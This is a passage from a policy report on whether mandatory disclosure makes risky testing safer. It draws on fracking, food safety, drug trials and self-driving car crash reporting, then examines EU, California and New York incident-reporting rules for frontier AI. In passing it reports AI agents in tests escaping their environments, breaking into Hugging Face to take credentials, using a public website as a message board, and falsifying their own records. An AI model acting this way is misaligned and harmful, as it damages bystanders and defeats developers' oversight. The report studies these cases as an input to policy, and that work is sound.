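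Levels of the salts that fracking wastewater leaves behind fell by 9% to 14% after the disclosure rules took effect. (Another version of Bonetti and colleagues' paper gives a range of 9% to 17%.) Salt levels usually jump three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and this jump became 22% smaller. Companies had fewer spills but drilled only slightly fewer wells, so most of the improvement came from greater care. This is encouraging for AI, where it would be better for a rule to make tests safer than only to reduce their number.

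Because the states chose when to adopt their rules, they might have acted when public anger was already pushing companies to improve, but Bonetti and colleagues looked for this and concluded that it didn't explain their results. Salt levels also didn't fall significantly in areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. The health benefit is unclear, because earlier research had found pollution well below toxic levels.

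The forms covered methods, such as the chemicals used, but not outcomes, such as spills. Companies could also keep the names of some chemicals secret. But outsiders could learn a good deal about the outcomes by sampling the water.

### Restaurant grades and chicken plants

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, diners paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%. That estimate became famous, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

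That estimate now looks doubtful. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades were introduced, and that illness then fell across the region. When they applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defend their comparison with the rest of the state but accept that the fall is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That would mean one county's rule quickly reduced illness across the region, which Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) question in the title of their response, *Did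 Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in inspection scores. Higher scores don't prove that restaurants became safer, because inspectors can start grading more generously, as the Transparency Policy Project reports they did in San Diego. More recently, Food Safety Magazine described a study in which areas that posted grades at restaurants had fewer outbreaks between 2016 and 2018, though those areas may have differed in other ways.

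Evidence from chicken-slaughter plants is more favourable. Government inspectors test carcasses for salmonella, and in 2008 the US Department of Agriculture began naming the plants with poor results. Bovay (2020) estimates in *Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure* that this reduced the share of contaminated samples by about 55%. The threat of publication may have caused much of the drop, since Ollinger and Bovay found in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* that plants had already improved after a 2006 warning that publication was coming. Neither study has a proper control group, because the policy covered nearly every plant, so better technology or stricter buyers could explain some of the change.

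Plants also responded to the exact terms of the rule. The department named a plant if at least 7 of 51 carcasses were contaminated, and in 2011 it lowered the limit to 6. It also stopped naming plants in the middle category. Mid-ranking plants tended to improve, but the worst ones became worse, and average contamination more than doubled. Under one version of the rules, plants became less careful once they had so few contaminated samples that they could no longer reach the limit.

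An AI rule that covers only "serious" incidents could have a similar weakness, because a developer would gain little by reducing incidents just below that threshold. Publishing the number of incidents of each kind would avoid relying on a single threshold.

### Drug trials

Drug trials are the closest parallel to AI tests, because companies have to publish what happened in an experiment. A 2007 US law set fines of $10,000 a day for unreported results, but the government didn't enforce it, and results were reported for only 39.5% of trials within a year. The Final Rule took effect in 2017. It set clearer requirements and extended them to trials of drugs that never reach the market.

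*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in a few hundred patients, before and after the Final Rule. The share with published results two years after completion rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones. Companies had been more likely to hide their failures, and the rule narrowed the gap from 25 percentage points to 17.

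Research also slowed after the rule. The median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days instead of 700. Companies followed up less than half of Phase 1 trials, the first tests in humans, with another trial of the same drug within a year, down from almost 70%. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active hospitals or clinics on average, compared with about eight before.

Rising costs or other changes around 2017 could also have slowed trials, so the comparison over time is weak evidence on its own. But Cunningham and colleagues give two better reasons to think companies were waiting for each other's results. Trials without a commercial sponsor also began to report far more results, yet they slowed much less. And from 2017, company cancer trials moved more slowly when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. A slowdown also appears in the data up to March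 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain it.

Some doubt remains, because trials had already begun to slow in 2015 and 2016. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, which the government announced in 2014, or something else may have slowed the trials. The study also doesn't measure whether patients were better or worse off.

After a failed trial, other companies became less likely to test drugs that worked in the same way but more likely to test other drugs in the same therapeutic class, probably because they now expected less competition. A published failure by one AI developer could likewise discourage rivals that use the same method and encourage those trying a different method for the same market.

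Delay also affects the two fields differently. Delaying a drug trial makes patients wait longer for a treatment, and the trial's participants have agreed to its risks. Delaying a live AI test can also protect bystanders who have not agreed to the risks, so an extra 200 days would not be entirely harmful.

### Company accounts in Europe

European rules force many companies to publish their accounts, with requirements that depend on company size. In *Reporting regulation and corporate innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2025) used the size thresholds to estimate how publication affects innovation. They found that it reduced the number of companies that innovate and the average company's spending on innovation, but not an industry's total spending. They also found that competitors, suppliers and customers, especially larger ones, learned from the published accounts, and that innovation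 became concentrated in fewer, mostly larger companies.

A disclosure rule for AI could similarly help the biggest developers at the expense of small ones, even if the industry did as much research overall as before. The parallel is loose, though, because companies disclose their finances every year even if they harm nobody, while a rule about dangerous tests could be limited to developers that run them.

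The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* describes a model in which managers who care about their company's short-term share price avoid innovative projects if they must publish bad results. This effect would matter most for AI developers with publicly traded shares, and it is a reason to consider sending some reports only to a regulator.

### Pressure, learning and enforcement

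Disclosure changed behaviour in these industries because somebody could use the information. The table compares them with AI agent tests.

| Activity | What the public could see | Who established the facts | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Violations and fines | Government inspectors | Workers |
| Fracking | Locations, operators and chemicals | Operators, with water samples as a check | Residents, newspapers, campaigners |
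| Chicken slaughter | Names of plants with poor test results | Government inspectors | Commercial buyers |
| Drug trials | Trial results | Drug companies | Rivals |
| AI agent tests | Mostly what developers or victims chose to publish | Mostly developers | Rivals, business customers, state governments |

Disclosure rules for fracking worked mainly through public pressure. After they took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, campaign groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. Those counties may differ in other ways, but spills also fell more where public pressure had grown, which supports this explanation.

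People at risk from AI agents would find it much harder to organise than residents near a well, who live in the same place and can protest together. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, for example, have little in common except that agents affected them both. Buyers also put less pressure on AI developers than on chicken plants, because the bystanders often aren't customers. Chicken plants sell to commercial buyers, many of which already demanded stricter standards than the government did.

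Self-driving cars are closer to fracking, because the people at risk share a city and can press its politicians to stop the tests. For AI agents, pressure from the developers' own staff may be the best substitute for this local pressure. Johnson's results suggest that bad publicity matters more when workers have bargaining power, and skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. But the researchers would be acting on behalf of strangers, whereas OSHA's press releases concerned the workers' own safety.

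AI developers clearly learn from rivals' disclosures, since OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its records. What they learn depends on what the reports contain. Bonetti and colleagues cite research suggesting that fracking companies used the public forms to copy the chemical mixes of more productive wells. Copying may have helped them produce more gas, but it would not have prevented spills, which depend on how a company handles its wastewater. In AI, a report explaining how an agent got out of its test environment would help other developers prevent the same accident, but details of the agent's performance would mainly help them compete.

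Disclosure can also make rules easier to enforce. Drug companies must register many trials in advance, so outsiders can see which results are missing. Medical journals strengthened the requirement in 2005 by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start. New registrations rose from 30 a week to 220. Journals can't put the same pressure on AI developers, which can release a product without publishing a paper. But a large customer or an insurer could refuse to deal with a developer that didn't register its tests.

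A register of risky AI tests would have made it easier for California to ask OpenAI about missing results. But neither a register nor a test plan would have covered Anthropic's break-ins, so developers would also need to report accidents from unregistered tests.

### What does not carry over to AI

Anyone can sample a river, but most of the evidence about AI tests is in the developers' own records, although outside researchers have found traces of agents in public web logs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and transport, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get such access. If a government copied the fracking forms without giving inspectors access to developers' logs, it would be relying on companies to describe their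 own accidents honestly.

Raji and colleagues also warn that companies' internal audits tend to overlook people who are affected by a product but don't use it. A company that makes software for the police, for example, will naturally pay more attention to police officers than to the community they patrol. Developers left to decide which test outcomes are important enough to report might overlook bystanders in the same way.

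The deadlines in other industries would be too long for AI. Drug companies have a year to publish their results, and fracking companies typically have 30 to 120 days to file their forms. If OpenAI had waited a year to disclose its part in the Hugging Face attack, other developers could have made the same mistake in thousands of tests.

Drug companies also have better protection against copying. A patent can stop a rival from selling a drug even after the rival has read the trial results, but an AI developer that publishes a successful training method may have no such protection. Free riding could therefore be a bigger problem in AI if the reports revealed how a system worked, though reports limited to accidents would reveal less.

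These studies measure common harms, such as safety violations, salty water and contaminated chicken, because researchers need many cases to detect a change. They can't show whether disclosure prevents rare disasters, which cause much of the concern about advanced AI. To find out whether an AI disclosure rule worked, a government would have to count near misses and small accidents, starting before the rule took effect. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a rise in reports came from more dangerous tests or more honest developers.

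## What have the reporting rules for self-driving car tests achieved?

Self-driving cars have been subject to outcome disclosure rules for longer than any other use of AI. Companies testing in California have had to report collisions and disengagements since 2014, and the federal government has collected crash reports since 2021. The crash reports help regulators open investigations quickly and let researchers compare the cars with human drivers. The disengagement reports were much less useful, and California abolished them in 2026.

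### California's first rules

Under California's original rules, which Autoblog (2014) reprinted, a company needed $5 million of insurance and a one-year permit costing $150 for ten cars and twenty drivers. It had to report within ten days any collision that caused damage or injury, and summarise its disengagements once a year.

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off a test car's automated mode because the company detected a failure of the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". The yearly report gave the type of road, who or what had switched the system off, and the cause in plain language. It also gave the miles each car had driven in automated mode, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

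Disengagements were attractive largely because they happen often. Deaths are so rare that counting them reveals little about the safety of a small test fleet. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. No company could do that before it put cars on the road.

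### The death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that its cars needed a driver's constant attention and so did not count as autonomous. California cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, where companies did not have to report disengagements.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates serious accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside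 marked crossings. When the software calculated that a collision was coming, it waited a second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent braking at false alarms.

The test driver had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and it rarely checked video of its drivers to see whether they were watching the road. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

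People inside Uber had seen warning signs. The Information later reported that a manager, Robbie Miller, had written to executives days before the crash to complain that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. According to the New York Times, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. Waymo, Google's sister company, had reported nearly 5,600 miles between disengagements in California. The two companies may have counted differently, but a gap that wide was reason for Arizona's officials to question Uber, which had no duty to give them its figure.

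Outcome figures would probably not have exposed the worst problems, though. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The lone driver, the disabled brakes and the unwatched video were all part of Uber's methods, which is a good reason to make testers disclose some of their methods as well as their results. The NTSB recommended that the federal government require every company to submit a safety assessment, which was voluntary at the time, before testing on public roads.

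Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### A federal duty to report crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Until 2021, it learned about crashes of automated cars from the news, the police or companies that volunteered the information, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In June 2021, it ordered 108 companies to report these crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers both self-driving systems and driver assistance that steers and brakes while a person supervises.

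The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), is hard to evade. It applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the car return control to the driver just before impact. It also covers a crash between two other vehicles if the automated car allegedly contributed to it. A news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting deadline, even if the company hasn't verified the allegation. The fine for a late, incomplete or false report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

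### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, tested the order's limits in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless taxis. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company left it out of its first two reports to NHTSA. Cruise staff also met state and city officials that day and played them a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging. A poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging in the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another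 government agency. Cruise disputed this. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive.

Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500. It also admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The payments totaled about $2.1 million, which a company of its size could easily afford.

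Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended them on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited cost and competition, so the crash was only one of the causes. But a human driver had started the accident, and Cruise might have recovered much sooner if it had described the whole event on the first day.

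The omission was discovered because the taxi had recorded the dragging and more than one agency was asking about it. If Cruise had held the only evidence and dealt with a single official, the false account might have gone uncorrected.

### What the government changed in 2025

In April 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. The table compares the rules before and after the change took effect in June, using NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

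| | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Air bag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | Report within five days, for self-driving systems only |
| Other self-driving crashes | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
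| Estimated work for all companies | 31,319 hours a year | 19,208 hours a year |

NHTSA's reasons for the change in the first row are fairly convincing. A one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to phone NHTSA straight away about the most serious crashes. The change in the third row is harder to defend. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that companies no longer have to report a crash under driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing. Some of those crashes could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

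The public sees most of each report. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep only three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The written account matters most because it is probably the only part that would have shown that Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian. A company in the same position today could tell NHTSA the truth and still try to keep it from the public.

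The order expires in 2028, but the government's plans for 2025 included a rule to make most of it permanent, according to the law firm Sidley. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also working on performance requirements, with tests of how the cars behave in particular situations, and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

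### Why disengagements were a poor measure

In 2019 Waymo reported one disengagement for about every 13,200 miles in California, and Cruise one for about every 12,200. Aurora, which drove much less, reported roughly one every 100 miles. Judged by these rates alone, Aurora's cars would seem more than a hundred times worse than Waymo's.

The companies said the disengagement figures didn't show how good their cars were. Aurora told its drivers to take over whenever a car met a situation it had not yet learned to handle, even if nothing had gone wrong. Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise for most of its history, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo said the measure gave no useful insight into its system and didn't distinguish it from others. Waymo and Cruise had two of the best scores, so they weren't criticizing the measure just to excuse poor results.

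Driving conditions alone can produce large differences in disengagement rates. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles in identical cars, which need a driver's help once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 500 miles in a city centre. One company drives 90% of its miles in the suburbs and reports 29 disengagements, or one every 3,400 miles. The other drives 90% in the city and reports 181, or one every 550 miles. The second company looks six times worse, although its testing is harder and probably more useful.

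Waymo's average rose to about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 and fell to about 8,000 in 2021, when it expanded its testing in San Francisco. The expansion may explain the fall, since the cars are unlikely to have become almost four times worse in a year.

The measure also gives companies a reason to intervene less, which is a more serious fault. A test driver who is unsure whether the car has seen a cyclist should take over, but a company that wants to show investors a low number of disengagements could tell its drivers to wait and see. Most of the time the car would brake and the company would have one fewer disengagement to report, but sometimes the car would not brake. A rule meant to protect bystanders could therefore put them in more danger, though nobody has shown how often companies gave such instructions.

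### What California collects now

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the department no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety, because drivers often take over for routine reasons or as a precaution. It also says that the old rule required companies to report all such disengagements, but the rule covered only failures and cases where safety required the driver to take over. The definition was perhaps less of a problem than each company deciding for itself what safety required.

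The companies now send the DMV data every month. When there is a driver in the car, they report each time the driver takes over because of a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. When there is no driver, they report each time a car gets stuck and needs a person to move it. They also report hard braking and the miles their cars drive. The DMV gave them 120 days to prepare, so the new reports began only around the end of August 2026, and it is too early to judge them.

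The new measure of failures still leaves a good deal to the company's judgement. Uber's software in Tempe worked as designed, but the design was bad. If a driver had grabbed the wheel in time, a company could argue under today's rules that there had been no malfunction and nothing to report. The DMV might disagree, since its list of possible causes includes the actions of other road users. Unless it settles this early, companies will again count failures in different ways.

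Hard braking is closer to a measure of near misses, and cars can record it automatically. A company must report an event if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. But the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The DMV chose this threshold because sudden braking is more likely to cause a collision on fast roads, and because it wanted to avoid counting sensible caution as a fault. So a company doesn't have to report it when a car brakes hard and stops just short of a cyclist on an ordinary San Francisco street, where the limit is usually 25. It also doesn't have to report a car that fails to brake at all, unless the car hits something.

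For collisions, California now accepts the same reports that companies send to NHTSA, and it will keep requiring them even if the federal government cancels its order. This saves work, but if a company left something out, as Cruise did, both agencies would receive the same incomplete report. The DMV can ask for more information about any incident, but it would have to do so quite often to make up for this.

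The rules also provide information that comes from outside the company. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), police can now issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV, normally within 72 hours of receiving it. The DMV can respond by limiting the size of the company's fleet or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Before 2026, the DMV's main option was to suspend or revoke a permit, which is too drastic for moderate problems.

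Robotaxi companies must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules do not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Crash reports have one great advantage over disengagements, which is that human drivers crash too. Nobody can say how often a human driver disengages.

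The comparison with human drivers still takes care, because a self-driving company has to report a low-speed scrape, while most people who scrape a parked car never tell the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damage property, and about 32% of those that injure someone, are not reported to the police. Comparing simple counts would therefore make self-driving cars look worse than they are. To avoid this, researchers focus on crashes that are almost always recorded, such as those with a serious injury or an air bag deployment, and adjust the human figures for missing reports.

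The largest such study is by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues (2025) used the company's federal crash reports to compare 56.7 million miles without a driver with human driving on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The 85% figure comes from only a few crashes, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

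Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but the crash reports are public and companies can be penalized for lying in them, so outsiders can repeat most of the calculation. The weak point is the mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so if a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders can count its crashes but can't calculate a crash rate. NHTSA could fix this by adding mileage to its reporting form.

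Crash data can also show the conditions in which self-driving cars do poorly. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. The automated cars did better in most conditions, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn or dusk and about twice as high in turns. The study can't give true crash rates because it lacks data on how far the cars drove in each condition, but engineers at every company can use it to decide which conditions to investigate.

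Statistics that companies publish by choice are less reliable, because a company can choose the comparisons that make it look good. In June 2026, two senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash figures that Tesla publishes for its "Full Self-Driving" software (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, 2026).

### Why companies keep the rest

The compulsory reports leave out most of what an engineer would want to know. Public crash data often lacks the car's speed at impact, its exact path and what its sensors recorded. Companies have this information but rarely share it.

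In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who work with crash data at self-driving companies about what keeps companies from sharing it. Tools for sharing data already exist, and the interviews suggested that companies mainly lack a reason to use them. Sorting through millions of miles of driving to find and label the dangerous moments is expensive, and the finished collection shows how a company trains its software. Even teams within one company were reluctant to share. The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than a public good.

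Twelve people are too few to represent a whole industry, but their answers fit the economic models described earlier, in which a firm has no reason to warn its rivals, and better tools for sharing data won't give it one.

The interviewees' view is ethically awkward because people in the street bear some of the risk of gathering this knowledge. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, compare road tests with research in emergency medicine. An unconscious patient can't agree to take part in a trial, so American rules require researchers to consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Pedestrians can't individually agree to a road test either. *Mutual Benefit* argues that sharing data with the public would let a community give something like informed consent, and would return some of the benefit to the people who bore the risk. It would also stop companies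 from repeating each other's dangerous tests. On this view, companies should have to share detailed records of disengagements, near misses and crashes.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a common simulator in which companies would recreate the road situations that caused trouble, without revealing how their own software handles them. Every developer could then test its software against a scenario such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. The NTSB's report on the Tempe accident already made one such situation public, but only after a death.

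### Choosing what to report

A good safety measure is hard for a company to improve without driving more safely. Crashes that injure people nearly meet this standard, because hospitals, police and victims also know about them. Disengagements fell far short of it, because the company controlled both when they happened and how they were recorded. Anyone who asks AI laboratories to count how often staff had to stop an agent will face the same problem, since a laboratory could lower the number by stopping its agents less often.

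A rule limited to crashes is reliable but misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. The federal order covers only crashes, so it does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. California's police notices could catch such cases when an officer happens to be there.

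Regulators can also weaken a measure by changing it. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, which made later totals smaller even if the cars drove exactly as before. Anyone comparing totals over time has to leave those crashes out of the earlier years, or the rule change will look like an improvement in safety. California's disengagement series has ended. It was a poor series, but collecting it alongside the new measures for a year or two would have shown how they relate.

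It is much harder to establish whether the reporting rules themselves made testing safer. NHTSA says its order has helped it follow up crashes, spot trends and open investigations, but this is the agency's assessment of its own programme and doesn't include how many crashes the order prevented. The crash studies compare automated cars with human drivers, not companies that had to report with companies that did not. California introduced its rules in the early years of testing there, so there is little earlier data to compare, and the technology has improved greatly since. Comparing California with Arizona wouldn't settle the question either, because companies choose where to test, as Uber did, and careful companies may choose differently from careless ones.

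## What must developers of advanced AI models report today when a test goes wrong?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models must report serious incidents to the authorities in the European Union and California. Both sets of rules define "serious" mainly by the harm done, so a test in which an agent breaks into a company and takes data may not count. No AI law in force requires developers to tell the public what happened. In October 2026 the White House demanded immediate disclosure of all incidents but named no penalty for failing to disclose.

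| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Do tests count? | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Disputed | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and national regulators |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and national regulators |
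| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | Yes, if the harm or risk is extreme | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | As in California | 72 hours | State officials |
| White House demand | All AI companies | Any incident involving their models | Yes | Immediately | Not specified, except that Anthropic had to tell the victims and the public |

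### Serious incidents in Europe

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, the AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so the duty applies to the leading laboratories and few others.

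The Act counts an incident as serious only if it causes certain kinds of harm, such as killing someone or seriously damaging property. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined. The definition doesn't specify, for example, whether stealing a company's passwords is serious harm to property.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Developers choose whether to sign it, and following it is one way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. One reason to set a shorter deadline for a breach than for a death is that a breach can spread to other networks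 while the developer writes its report.

The first report must give the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. It must send a final report explaining the root cause within 60 days after that, and keep its records for at least five years.

These deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so they do little about slow detection. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts of its April break-ins on 23 July. Under the five-day rule, a report on 28 July, about three months after the break-ins, would have been on time. Under the code, signatories should try to speed up detection by checking police reports, the news, social media and incident databases, and by making it easier for outsiders to report problems.

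It is less clear whether the Act covers tests at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an accidental escape from a closed test environment is part of the exempt research. But *Recital 115*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the duty arises when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The code also applies to a model's entire life. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches these cases.

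The Commission may soon have to take a position. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems or their use of a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

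In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their break-ins, including whether any organisations in the EU were affected. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the Commission's first attempt to enforce the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company that sells $10 billion a year. The AI Office gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

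Everything described so far goes only to officials, whom the Act requires to protect trade secrets. The code asks signatories to publish summaries of their risk assessments and safeguards where this is needed to manage the risks, but it doesn't ask them to publish incident reports.

### Critical safety incidents in California

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Since January 2026, they have had to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

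The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

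A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only certain ways the model could contribute, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 can apply to accidents in internal tests, because none of the four definitions requires the model to be on sale. The largest developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But most accidents in tests will be far too small to meet any of the definitions.

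Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California, and that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. The shorter deadline won't help much if the definition leaves developers with nothing they have to report.

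New York nearly had a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 also required developers to report cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request, or where technical controls failed critically, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The state later brought the law closer to California's.

### Why Europe and California gave different answers on Hugging Face

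OpenAI's agents took credentials and internal data from Hugging Face, but no one was hurt. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report it in Europe.

Much of the difference comes from the code's wording. It lists "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks, and doesn't require that anyone be injured. In California, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", while under the code the theft itself is a serious breach.

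California's rule on deception comes closest to fitting the case, because METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their records, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. A regulator could argue that hundreds of agents joining an attack shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the developer judges this first, when it decides whether to file a report, and has little reason to choose the stricter reading.

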